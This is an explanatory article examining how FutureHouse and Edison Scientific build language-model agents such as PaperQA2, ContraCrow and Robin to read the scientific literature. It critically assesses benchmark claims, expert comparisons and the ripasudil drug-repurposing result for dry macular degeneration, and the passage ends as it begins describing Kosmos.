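# FutureHouse, Sakana and the attempt to automate literature-heavy research

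## Why FutureHouse and others want machines to read the scientific literature

FutureHouse is a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco that builds "AI scientists", systems of language-model agents meant to carry out several stages of research, from reading papers to proposing hypotheses, analysing data and writing reports. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next words, which enables it to answer questions, summarise and write code. Sam Rodriques, who founded FutureHouse in 2023 with the chemist Andrew White, traces the idea to his doctoral work on the brain at MIT. In MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025), he said that even if people had all the information they needed to understand the brain, they would not know it, "because nobody has time to read all the literature". He added that anyone who did read it all still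 could not assemble it into a comprehensive theory.

Rodriques said only that the facts about the brain could already be in print without anyone noticing. It is hard to see how anyone could check this without doing the reading first. In *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, he recalled spending six months at the end of his doctorate at a desk, analysing one very large data set and reading papers. When FutureHouse went public, he described a similar problem across biology. He wrote in *Announcing FutureHouse* (2023) that the field lacks human effort as well as data and computing power, since journals publish thousands of biology papers a day and no individual can read them.

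### The burden of knowledge

Economists had described the wider problem well before language models. Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argued that if knowledge accumulates as technology advances, each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer or learn a narrower field, but either way each person can do less alone, and research comes to depend on teams. Jones found in data on inventors that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork had all risen over time. The implication is that a society needs more and more researchers to keep its economy growing at the same pace.

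If Jones is right, software that reads papers could help with both the long training and the narrowness. A researcher who can ask a precise question about a neighbouring field and get a cited answer in minutes may not need to spend a year learning that field or recruit someone who has. Rodriques makes roughly this case in a 2024 interview, Freethink's *Can we automate science?*, where he says that science has slowed in this century partly because "there's too much knowledge now for us to sift through effectively". Moran's *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time* reports that the Stanford group behind the research assistant Biomni also began with the observation that papers, tools and data are growing exponentially while discovery gets slower and more expensive.

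Machine reading may relieve only part of the burden Jones described, because he wrote about education, which is more than access to papers. A cell biologist who receives a correct paragraph about statistics still has to know enough statistics to see that it is correct. Machine reading cuts the time spent searching and skimming, but it is much less clear that it cuts the years of training a person needs to judge the results.

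The burden of knowledge may also not be what slowed science down. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* offers two other possible reasons why research spending has grown without a matching rise in progress. Ideas may be as easy to find as ever but face more obstacles on the way to becoming products, or scientific institutions may waste the extra money. An AI system that reads the entire literature would do little about either problem.

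### How the software reads

Rodriques says that some groups use AI to model nature, training systems that predict the shape of a protein or design an antibody, while FutureHouse tries to model the process of doing science. He thinks this has to be done in words. "Natural language is the real language of science," he told MIT, arguing that people have no other way to state a discovery or reason about a hypothesis.

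A language model that answers from memory alone may hallucinate, producing a fluent but false statement or a reference to a paper that does not exist. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The model then answers from those passages and cites them, so a reader can check the answer against the cited papers. The search may still miss the right paper, and the model may misread the one it gets.

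An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses tools such as search or code. Rodriques gave Freethink the example of PaperQA2, FutureHouse's agent for literature search, which runs a search, examines the results, and keeps searching until it has enough information to answer. FutureHouse names many of its agents after crows because crows use tools, White told Duoto in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*. He had found that a model's answers became much more accurate once it could use a calculator or chemistry software, at a time when critics were comparing language models to parrots, which repeat what they hear.

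A system that reads all the biomedical literature will also absorb its many errors and inherit its gaps. Rodriques has long complained that biomedical papers are "unreliable by commission" and "unreliable by omission". He hopes that agents will rerun published analyses on the original data, which human readers seldom have time to do. That would catch mistakes in analysis, such as trying twenty statistical tests and reporting only the one that worked, but not invented data, which he conceded to Duoto would be as hard for a model to detect as for a person.

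### Whether reading is the bottleneck

Experiments are slow, and the data needed to settle a question often don't exist yet, so many biologists would say that reading was never what held them up. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution with almost no effort, often immediately. In those fields, software that generates and scores huge numbers of candidates has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had speculated that better-designed drugs might shorten clinical trials to a year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that the largest barriers to progress today are rarely a lack of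 intelligence.

Rodriques and White accept most of this. On Hard Fork, Rodriques agreed that clinical trials are the bottleneck in medicine, citing the enormous number of diseases that researchers can cure in mice. He called it "crazy" to expect AI to cure all diseases within a decade. Even without regulation, someone would have to manufacture a drug to a high standard, find enough patients, dose them and wait. If a drug that completely halted ageing existed today, he said, nobody would know for about ten years. He also does not expect a future model to answer the question of how to cure Alzheimer's disease, because he thinks people do not yet know enough to answer it, "even with infinite intelligence".

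In Latent Space's podcast interview *Automating Science* (2026), White says that even the best imaginable model could propose only a slightly cleverer first experiment, and after that "you just actually have to go measure things". He thinks the present obstacle is knowing which reagents the laboratory has, what the others cost and how long they take to arrive, rather than intelligence.

Rodriques argues that existing data hold many findings that nobody has had time to extract, and that companies don't plan their trials as well as current knowledge allows. A trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a modest improvement in the choice of trials would justify a lot of reading. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it is a smaller claim than the one about the brain. The dispute depends on how much useful knowledge lies unnoticed in what scientists have already published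 or recorded, compared with how much they still have to discover, which neither side can measure at present.

Two of White's remarks suggest caution about how much machines can gain from reading the literature. He says that in biology, which is very empirical, the top one per cent of people at predicting experimental results do about as well as the top quarter. White takes this as good news, since it would mean that today's models are already clever enough to automate a lot of science. But if the best predictors have so little advantage, knowing more of the literature may not improve predictions much either. He also says that FutureHouse's engineers first tried to build the shared memory of Kosmos, their later AI scientist, around literature alone, and that this failed. The design worked only when they added an agent that analyses data, because that agent could try an idea and see a result.

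Starting with reading still makes practical sense. Rodriques told Freethink that nobody can claim to do biology without testing hypotheses in a laboratory. FutureHouse runs one, but each of its robots could do only one thing, and people did the rest. He thought a robot that could anaesthetise a mouse and inject its tail vein was very far off. Language models, however, could already attempt the searching, analysing and proposing.

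### The organisations

FutureHouse launched in September 2023 and announced itself that November, with a ten-year mission to build semi-autonomous AI systems for research. Its main funder is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. White came from the University of Rochester, where he had worked on ChemCrow, an early agent that could plan and carry out chemical reactions.

On 1 May 2025 FutureHouse opened its agents to the public. Its announcement, *FutureHouse Platform* (Skarlinski, Nadolski and colleagues, 2025), called them "the first publicly available superintelligent scientific agents". FutureHouse based this claim on benchmarks of literature search and synthesis, whereas in writing about AI "superintelligent" usually means better than people at nearly everything. It also warned that Phoenix, the platform's chemistry agent, had undergone less testing and might make more mistakes.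 The announcement described science as "bottlenecked by data", meaning that there is too much data, and cited the 38 million papers on PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and more than 500,000 clinical trials.

In March 2025 Rodriques told Duoto that FutureHouse operated as a non-profit to keep commercial pressure away from the technology, though he could imagine spinning out a company if demand grew large enough. By November FutureHouse had spun out Edison Scientific. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) reported approaches from senior executives at six of the ten largest pharmaceutical companies and argued that philanthropic money should not pay for billing systems and customer support. The new company took over the platform and part of the staff, and launched Kosmos on the day of the company's announcement (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025, *Kosmos*). Rodriques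 and White said they would run both organisations for the time being, with controls on conflicts of interest, and Rodriques was still chief executive of both in 2026.

Edison has since moved towards making drugs. It has $70 million from investors including Spark Capital and Triatomic Capital. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with the drug company Incyte, and in June Edison Scientific (2026) described a second partnership, which aims to create new biotech companies. Edison also publishes benchmarks and models on a research site, *Edison Advances*. The first new result there is a model that reads the diagrams of molecules in patents. Edison's staff built the model by directing Kosmos to do much of the research. FutureHouse keeps to basic biology. Its featured news item, dated 23 September 2026, is titled "Millennium Problems for Biology".

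Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, works towards the same goal in a different science. Its system, The AI Scientist, does research in machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program. Sakana is a useful comparison because its experiments need no mice or reagents and produce results within hours, which removes most of the difficulty that Zitnik describes.

Newer companies make nearly the same argument about the volume of papers. Autoscience, which also uses AI to improve AI models, raised $14 million in seed funding in early 2026. Its chief executive, Eliot Cowan, told Semafor that a person struggles to read ten papers a week, whereas AI systems can read 17,000 and work out which matter for a given modelling problem.

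### Finding, combining and judging novelty

Cowan goes from reading papers to knowing which ones matter, and the general claim that AI can absorb a literature also covers several different tasks. Three of these are finding, combining and judging novelty. Finding means locating what someone has written, such as studies that measured the effect of drug A on protein B. Combining means drawing something useful from several sources together. If one paper shows that drug A lowers protein B, and another, from a different field, shows that protein B drives disease C, then drug A might treat disease C. Judging novelty means deciding whether anyone has already proposed that treatment.

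Among the FutureHouse agents that Skarlinski and colleagues presented, Crow gives short answers with citations, Falcon writes long reviews from many sources, and Owl answers the question "Has anyone done X before?"

A system may be good at finding facts in papers but bad at combining them. Anyone can check a single fact by opening the paper it came from. A conclusion drawn from several papers is harder to check because none of them contains it, and it may be wrong even if every source is right, for instance because one study used mice and the other used human cells at a far lower dose. Rodriques allowed for this problem in his remark about the brain, when he doubted that people who had read everything could build the theory.

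Novelty is even harder to establish, because the user has to trust that the search would have found the idea if someone had already proposed it. The earlier proposal may use different vocabulary, or appear in a thesis or patent that the search does not cover. Missing one paper in twenty does little damage to a review, but if that paper contains the idea, the claim to novelty is false. This matters for the numbers that companies advertise. The Milken Institute's 2026 biography *Samuel Rodriques* credits Kosmos with more than 10,000 "novel scientific findings" since its launch, a count that means little unless someone has checked the findings against earlier publications.

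An idea can also be new but not worth testing. White calls the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing "taste", and considers it the frontier for these systems. He told Latent Space that FutureHouse once tried to teach taste by asking people which of its agents' hypotheses they preferred. People responded to the tone, the number of specific facts and figures, and whether the experiment looked feasible. They paid little attention to what would change if the hypothesis were true.

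## Tests of literature search against human experts: PaperQA2

Finding information is the easiest of these tasks to test, because an examiner can write a question whose answer is in one known paper and check whether a system answers it correctly. FutureHouse ran such a test in 2024, comparing its literature agent PaperQA2 with nine people trained in biology or a related science. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* that PaperQA2 matched or exceeded experts at answering questions from papers and writing encyclopedia-style summaries, and that it could detect contradictions between papers. Skarlinski, Cox and their colleagues all worked at FutureHouse, which also oversaw the writing of the questions and paid the people who answered them.

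### How PaperQA2 answers a question

PaperQA2 gives an agent four tools, for searching, gathering evidence, following citations and writing an answer. The agent can use them in any order and use any of them more than once.

PaperQA2 usually first turns the question into a short keyword query, which it sends to services such as Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers. A search returns about a dozen candidates. It takes the papers whose full text it can get and cuts the text into passages of several thousand characters.

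The software then converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when two texts have similar meanings. It keeps the 30 passages closest to the question. A language model reads each of these separately, summarises the parts that relate to the question and scores the passage's relevance out of ten. The summaries are less than a fifth as long as the passages, so the model that writes the answer can draw on far more text. This step can also raise the ranking of a useful passage that the embeddings placed too low.

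If a passage scores eight or more, the agent can look up the works that its source paper cites and later papers that cite the source paper. When it starts from several such papers, it keeps only works linked by citation to at least a third of them. Finally, a model writes an answer from the best 5 to 15 summaries, with a citation for each part, or replies that it cannot answer.

FutureHouse's *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes one case in which the agent corrected its own search. The question concerned the position of one amino acid inside mSandy2, a fluorescent protein. The agent's first query used most of the question's technical terms and found one paper. It then tried a broader query about the protein's structure, which found two more. On average the agent ran 1.26 searches and drew on 14.5 papers per question, at a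 cost of one to three dollars.

### Which steps mattered

The engineers also removed or changed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Removing the summarising and scoring step lowered accuracy more clearly than any other removal. The step needs a capable model, though. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy was lower than with no summaries at all. Summarising more passages helped a lot up to about ten passages and only slightly after that. Accuracy also fell when the team replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of search, evidence and answer, because the system could no longer retry a poor search.

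PaperQA2 found the right paper significantly more often when it followed citations, but the effect on accuracy fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). Later work outside FutureHouse gives stronger support for following citations. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) built a pipeline that reads a whole paper, searches for works it should cite, and then follows their bibliographies to find more. On a benchmark of 250 papers, the pipeline found more than 80% of the works in the human reference lists, compared with less than 20% for an ordinary search.

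Sahu and colleagues also question whether those lists are a good standard. A language model rated only 51% of the human citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% for the best AI rankings. But the model may misjudge relevance, and researchers often cite a paper for a method or data set even when its topic is far from their own.

The choice of embedding model, the length of the passages and the quality of the text extraction made little difference to PaperQA2's accuracy. Skarlinski and colleagues suggest that extraction mattered little because questions in their test can often be answered from one passage in one paper. Their results are therefore a good guide to building a system that looks up facts, but less so for work that depends on tables or on many passages at once.

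### LitQA2 and the human annotators

The test, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about biology papers. The question writers chose papers less than three years old and asked about details that appear in the main text but not in the abstract, and ideally in no other paper. They discarded questions that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source. Every question includes the option "insufficient information", which is occasionally the right answer.

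The nine human annotators held doctorates in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. They received the questions in sets of 20 and had up to a week for each set. They could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions. FutureHouse asked them not to use AI but had no way to enforce this. They earned $3 to $12 per question, or about $50 to $100 an hour by their own estimates of their time. They gave 266 answers in all, so the human score for most questions is based on one person's answer.

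FutureHouse reported accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. PaperQA2 had a precision of 85.2% and an accuracy of 66.0%, while the humans averaged 73.8% and 67.7%. Dividing accuracy by precision gives the share of questions attempted, about 78% for PaperQA2 and 92% for the humans. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction. The table includes the first PaperQA, from 2023, which FutureHouse ran on the same questions.

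| Per 100 questions (approximate) | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Human annotators | 68 | 24 | 8 |
| PaperQA (2023) | 37 | 11 | 52 |

"Superhuman" therefore describes PaperQA2's precision but not its accuracy. It found about as many right answers as the annotators and gave half as many wrong ones. This is useful because a wrong answer can waste weeks of a researcher's time, while a refusal only means another search. But a system can easily raise its precision by declining more often. The first PaperQA had a precision of 76.5%, already above the human average, although it answered little more than a third of the questions correctly.

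The annotators also had less reason than PaperQA2 to decline to answer. Their bonus rose with their overall score, and the published rules mention no deduction for wrong answers, so a guess could only help them. PaperQA2 was instructed to say that it could not answer if the evidence was insufficient. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, similarly criticizes most tests of language models for encouraging guessing by not penalizing wrong answers.

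Suppose the annotators guessed at random among four options on 14 of every 100 questions. They would have got three or four of these right. If they had declined all 14 instead, they would have had about 64 right answers and 14 wrong ones, a precision of roughly 82%, close to PaperQA2's. Nobody knows how often they guessed, so the true gap could be anywhere between this smaller gap and the published one.

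FutureHouse had used LitQA2 to design PaperQA2, so it also had to show that it had not simply tuned the system to those questions. It wrote 101 of the 248 questions after finishing most of the engineering, and accuracy on these was about the same as on the older ones. But precision, the measure behind the superhuman claim, was about ten points lower on the new questions with each of the three language models for which the team published the comparison. With GPT-4-Turbo, it fell from 91.3% to 81.8%. The new questions may have been harder, and 82% is still above the annotators' average.

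In a later round, some annotators scored above 90% on questions where earlier annotators had averaged 66%. The team discovered that websites had copied part of LitQA2 from the code-sharing site GitHub, so the answers turned up on Google, which PaperQA2 does not search. The team threw out the affected results.

LitQA2 tests the ability to find information in papers. Each answer appears in one passage of one paper, and the questions concern such obscure details that knowing the field well helps little, so the annotators were mostly searching. PaperQA2 used about 15 papers per question, a tiny part of any literature, and could not use papers whose full text was unavailable to it. A high score is good evidence that an agent can locate a stated fact, but little evidence that it knows a field well, which would include knowing which findings specialists no longer believe.

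### WikiCrow and the standard set by Wikipedia

Writing a summary comes closer to combining information than answering a single question does. WikiCrow, a system built on PaperQA2, writes an encyclopedia article about a human gene by asking PaperQA2 about the gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, then joining the answers. FutureHouse generated articles on 240 genes that already had Wikipedia articles. Each took about eight minutes and cost $4.48.

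Four experts then graded 375 statements from WikiCrow and Wikipedia without being told which came from which. They checked whether each statement had a citation and whether the cited work supported it. The citation did not support the statement in 13.5% of cases for WikiCrow and 24.9% for Wikipedia. Another 3.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 13.6% of Wikipedia's had no citation. Skarlinski and colleagues reviewed the faulty statements and attributed 12 of WikiCrow's and 26 of Wikipedia's to reasoning errors, meaning that the statement contradicted its sources or went beyond them. Most of the others were probably correct facts attached to the wrong reference.

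An earlier version often confused one gene with another. In a sample of 40 articles from February 2024, this confusion accounted for six of the nine errors the engineers found. They changed the system so that every summary included the name of the gene it described, and in the later test only 2 of 171 statements contained this error.

Wikipedia is a fairly weak standard for comparison. Only 3,639 of the 19,255 human protein-coding genes had an article that was more than a stub, and volunteers write these articles. The grading rules also counted a citation as inadequate if it led to a database that the reader would have to query, so some of the Wikipedia statements marked as failures were true but poorly referenced. Nobody graded whether an article covered what matters most about the gene, so an article made up of trivial, carefully cited facts would have scored very well. About one WikiCrow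 statement in seven still had a citation that did not support it, an error rate that an editor would not accept in a specialist review.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) is a more demanding comparison. Experts judged literature reviews on topics within their expertise, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. In about 3,000 judgments, AI systems won only 23.0% of the decisive matches against human drafts. They lagged furthest behind on structure and on suggestions for further research. These results don't conflict with WikiCrow's, because the systems and the task are different. An AI system may cite its sources more reliably than Wikipedia's volunteers and still write a worse review than a specialist.

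### ContraCrow and contradictions between papers

ContraCrow uses PaperQA2 to look for published findings that contradict a given paper. It extracts the paper's claims, searches the literature on each one, and places the result on an 11-point scale from explicit agreement to explicit contradiction. FutureHouse counted a score of eight or more as a contradiction.

The team first tested ContraCrow on true and false statements made from LitQA2 questions. It classified 73% of them correctly and wrongly flagged 7% of the true ones. The team also wrote 42 statements on which, as far as it knew, nobody had published, and ContraCrow reported a lack of evidence for 98% of them. This result is relevant to judging novelty, but it does not show whether ContraCrow would recognise an old idea in unfamiliar vocabulary.

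FutureHouse then ran ContraCrow on 93 randomly chosen biology papers, and it flagged an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. One concerned LEF1, a protein found in bowel tumours. A 2010 paper had linked high levels of it to longer survival, and a study published the next year found the opposite. Experts reviewed 100 of the flagged claims, along with ContraCrow's reasoning and the passages it cited, and agreed with 70%. FutureHouse concluded that biology papers contain an average of at least 1.64 contradictions that a person would confirm.

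The team suspected that seeing the reasoning might sway the experts, so they ran a second test without it. Five experts read 30 claims and the passages PaperQA2 had retrieved for each, then decided whether there was a contradiction. They agreed with one another on 75% of claims and with ContraCrow on only 60%. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree half the time. The test was small, but it suggests that the 70% partly reflects how persuasive the explanations were. If so, 1.64 is not a safe minimum. Skarlinski and colleagues thought ContraCrow was probably overconfident. In the first test, too, experts upheld claims scored nine or ten no more often than claims scored eight.

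A correctly detected contradiction doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. ContraCrow flagged a 1985 paper that reported a protein only in the fluid inside human cells, because later work had also found it on membranes. Deciding whether two papers conflict, studied different conditions, or were just written in different decades takes judgement about the field. On this task, the experts agreed with one another clearly more often than with ContraCrow.

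### Newer agents and harder tests

Other groups soon matched PaperQA2 on its own benchmark. *AstaBench* (2025) reports that PaperFinder, a search agent from the Allen Institute for AI, achieved results very similar to PaperQA2's, although PaperFinder's index held only the abstract of the relevant paper for 114 of the 199 questions used.

By 2026 a general-purpose model with a search tool could answer more accurately than the 2024 annotators. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a version of LitQA2 without answer options, which makes guessing much harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ordinary web search reached an accuracy of 70.3% and a precision of 76.2%. With Librarian, a search tool for the life sciences, the figures rose to 78.9% and 82.6%. Copies of LitQA2 online may have raised the web-search score. With either tool, GPT-5.4 declined to answer far less often than PaperQA2 had. By the same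 subtraction as before, it was wrong on about 22 of every 100 questions with web search and 17 with Librarian, compared with PaperQA2's 12 on the multiple-choice version.

Edison Scientific has since replaced the set of tests that includes LitQA2. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,900 tasks, including LitQA3, which has 168 questions and no multiple-choice options. Most of the literature tasks require a system to find the source itself. The best scores on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard vary widely depending on where the answer appears.

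| Where the answer lies | Best score |
|---|---|
| Clinical trial records | 93.3% |
| Patents | 90.9% |
| Main text of a paper (LitQA3) | 85.1% |
| A table in a paper | 70.0% |
| A biological database | 45.3% |
| A figure in a paper | 42.6% |
| A paper's supplementary files | 36.8% |

Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page was last updated on 23 March 2026, so the leaderboard lacks the stronger models released since, which probably score higher. A June 2026 rerun outside the company closely matched the main-text result. GPT-5.2 with tools scored 79.9% on LitQA3, according to Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page, against 81.5% in the original paper. But the published results compare models only with one another, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.1%.

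On questions about figures, the best model answered 66.3% correctly when given the image and 64.4% when given the whole paper, but only 42.6% when it also had to find the paper. Much of a biology paper's evidence is in its figures and supplementary files, so a system that reads only the main text misses much of the evidence even in the papers it finds.

LABBench2 also tests judgement about sources by asking why a panel of experts excluded a particular study from a systematic review, a type of article that gathers all the evidence on one question. The best model scored an impressive 90.0%, but a model can tell from the question that the study has a flaw. A researcher relying on a literature agent needs the agent to notice the flaw without a hint.

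In February 2026 Edison released PaperQA3, which can read figures and tables. In *Introducing PaperQA3*, White, Braza and colleagues (2026) give an example from the paper on AlphaFold2, a system for predicting protein structures. Many researchers believed that one component was essential, but removing it made only a modest difference. PaperQA3 found this result in a chart, as the paper's text did not mention it. The new version also checks whether a paper has been retracted, and it gives the agent more freedom, because newer language models no longer need PaperQA2's tightly controlled sequence of steps. The 2024 findings about which steps mattered may therefore not hold for current models. White and colleagues report accuracy gains of 15% to 45% over PaperQA2 and a higher score than GPT-5.2 Pro, but Edison ran these tests itself, on parts of its own benchmark.

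Combining sources is still much harder than finding them. Princeton's *SciConBench* tests whether agents can draw correct and complete scientific conclusions from the literature, and it blocks access to pages that contain the answers. The best agent in the original study scored 0.337, where 1 means it stated everything it should have and nothing false.

### How often models guess

A literature agent's precision depends partly on whether its language model declines to answer when it lacks the facts, and leading models differ widely in this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part. In the version released in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. On the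 earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. With a rate of 51%, the first answers about 20 of the other 40 wrongly, which gives it a precision of 75%. With a rate of 4%, the second answers only one or two wrongly, for a precision of 97%. A leaderboard based on accuracy alone would rank them equally. In the results that Artificial Analysis published for the October version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon came first on the score that penalises wrong answers.

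A model that makes up answers from memory may do better when given the right passage, which AA-Omniscience does not measure. But when a search fails, the model has to detect that none of the passages answers the question, as PaperQA2 did on about a fifth of LitQA2 questions.

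## Laboratory and dataset demonstrations: Robin and Kosmos

Answers to LitQA2 questions can be checked against a key, but testing a proposal to treat a disease with a drug that nobody has tried for it requires an experiment. FutureHouse ran such experiments in 2025 with Robin, a system that proposes existing drugs for a disease, analyses the results of laboratory tests and then proposes more drugs. Its best-known suggestion is ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for dry age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a leading cause of blindness with few treatments. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, looks for discoveries in data that scientists have already collected.

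### From 151 papers to ripasudil

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines three agents. Crow and Falcon, both based on PaperQA2, search the literature, and Finch writes and runs code to analyse experimental data. The user starts Robin by giving it the name of a disease.

For dry AMD, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model acting as a judge compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that supports the retina. These cells engulf and digest debris, a process called phagocytosis, which works poorly in people with AMD. Robin suggested looking for drugs that would increase phagocytosis. It then reviewed about 400 papers on RPE phagocytosis and AMD treatments and named 30 candidate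 drugs. Falcon wrote a report on each drug, and the judge ranked the candidates.

FutureHouse's scientists tested the top five entries, one of them a pair of drugs, on a line of human RPE cells. Finch's analysis identified Y-27632, a research compound that blocks enzymes called Rho kinases, or ROCK. Robin then suggested sequencing the treated cells' RNA to see which genes had changed in activity. The activity of one gene, ABCA1, had tripled. It codes for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of the cell, and RPE cells need this pump to stay healthy. Ghareeb and colleagues therefore consider ABCA1 a possible drug target. They did not test whether the extra ABCA1 benefits the cells, and they note that any drug that strongly increases phagocytosis might have the same effect on the gene.

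Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The strongest was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor. Japan has already approved it for glaucoma, so doctors know a good deal about its safety in the eye. The team used the highest dose it found in the literature for each drug, which made the concentration of ripasudil five times that of Y-27632. Ripasudil's better result may partly reflect the dose, and Ghareeb and colleagues agree that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

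### What people did

In Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues' *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), FutureHouse announced that people had carried out the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". But the preprint shows that people also chose which of the ranked drugs to test and changed the test itself. Robin had proposed feeding retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) cells fragments of photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells whose debris the RPE clears away in the eye. The team instead used fluorescent beads derived from *E. coli* bacteria because it had them available. A drug that helps cells swallow these beads may not help them as much with photoreceptor debris.

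A scientist also matched the RNA sequences to the human genome before Finch analysed them, and Finch relied heavily on prompts from experts in each kind of data. Robin also made few choices about its own procedure. It called its tools in the same order almost every time, so the engineers replaced the agent in charge with a fixed sequence of steps.

Experts influenced the ranking of drugs as well. They compared pairs of Robin's proposals, and another language model turned their preferences into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. When the same pair came up again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. White's doubts about teaching "taste" apply here, since the judge learned from expert preferences that were not very consistent. The comparison measures only agreement with experts, and a drug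 that experts like may still fail in the laboratory.

### A 7.5-fold effect or a 1.75-fold effect

In the first preprint, Finch calculated that ripasudil raised phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level in cells given only the solvent. A human analysis of the same experiment put the figure at 1.75 times. Ghareeb and colleagues gave the larger figure in the text and the smaller one in brackets, with a pointer to the supplement. BGR's *This AI System Found A Potential Cure For Blindness* repeated the larger figure.

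The data came from flow cytometry, in which a machine measures the fluorescence of thousands of cells one at a time. The analyst then draws boundaries on a plot to exclude debris, clumps and dead cells, and two competent people may draw them differently. Ghareeb and colleagues described the human analysis as similar to Finch's, except that it also removed background fluorescence. They wrote that this "proved minimal", so it is unlikely to explain the fourfold gap.

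*Put the Lab in the Loop*, an undated article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.89-fold for Robin's analysis and the same 1.75-fold for the human one. It credits a university that does not appear in the first preprint, so it seems to draw on a later version. The automated figure therefore changed after May 2025. FutureHouse's May 2026 update does not mention the change, and it is unclear whether the original error came from Finch's boundaries, its arithmetic or something else.

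Ripasudil increased phagocytosis in every version, so the basic finding holds. But the episode weakens the case for leaving the analysis to Finch. Robin can run ten separate analyses of the same data and look for a consensus, which should catch an occasional mistake but will not catch one that all ten runs share. In this case, only a person's analysis showed that something was wrong.

### Whether the idea was new

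The team traced Robin's suggestion of Y-27632 to a single paper in its literature search, which showed that the compound improved phagocytosis in RPE cells from human donors whose cells were poor at it. Other papers connected poor phagocytosis with AMD. Robin combined these findings, then moved from Y-27632 to a drug of the same class that doctors already use in the eye.

Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet AMD, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. A 2020 paper, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, had also tested ripasudil on RPE cells and named AMD among the diseases that such inflammation can cause. Ghareeb and colleagues claim only that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD because of their effect on phagocytosis. That may well be true, but a specialist who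 knew the earlier work would have needed only a small further step to propose the same thing.

Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the neuroscientist Konrad Kording read the preprint and then checked online whether people had already explored the strategy. He thought that anyone in the field would have seen it as a meaningful hypothesis. People on Twitter called it obvious in retrospect. White told Tran that this was "great", because it meant that people believed the idea, and that the debate would matter less than eventually helping patients. FutureHouse maintained that the idea would have been very hard to reach without its agents, but accepted that it was not a "move-37 moment", a reference to a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo.

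White's reply about usefulness doesn't address the critics' question about novelty. The preprint contains a better answer. Researchers understood by 2010 how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on its target, but it took another ten years and a large blind screen of drugs for anyone to notice that the same action protects hearing. An idea can be obvious once stated and still go unused for a decade. If Robin can find such ideas reliably, it doesn't matter much that each one is a small step.

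FutureHouse has since worded its claims more carefully. In May 2025, the preprint's abstract presented "a novel treatment" for dry AMD. When *Nature* published the work in May 2026, Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), referred to "potential treatments" that would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. On Edison's research site, Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, wrote of "drug-repurposing hypotheses". Neither the press release nor *Robin* reports evidence from patients.

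The *Nature* version also puts less emphasis on ripasudil and more on KL001, an experimental compound that affects the cells' daily rhythm. KL001 was already on the 2025 preprint's list of drugs for the cell test. FutureHouse says that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before, a stronger claim to novelty than it could make for ripasudil. But nobody has given KL001 to a person, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive. The *Nature* version also adds tests in RPE stem cells taken directly from human tissue, which should be closer to the eye than a laboratory cell line.

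### How Kosmos shares what it reads

Robin's agents had limited ways to pass information to each other. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so after enough steps a system begins to lose track of its earlier findings. Kosmos deals with this through what Edison calls a structured world model, which is something like an organised notebook that all the agents share. In AI, the term usually means a learned simulation of an environment.

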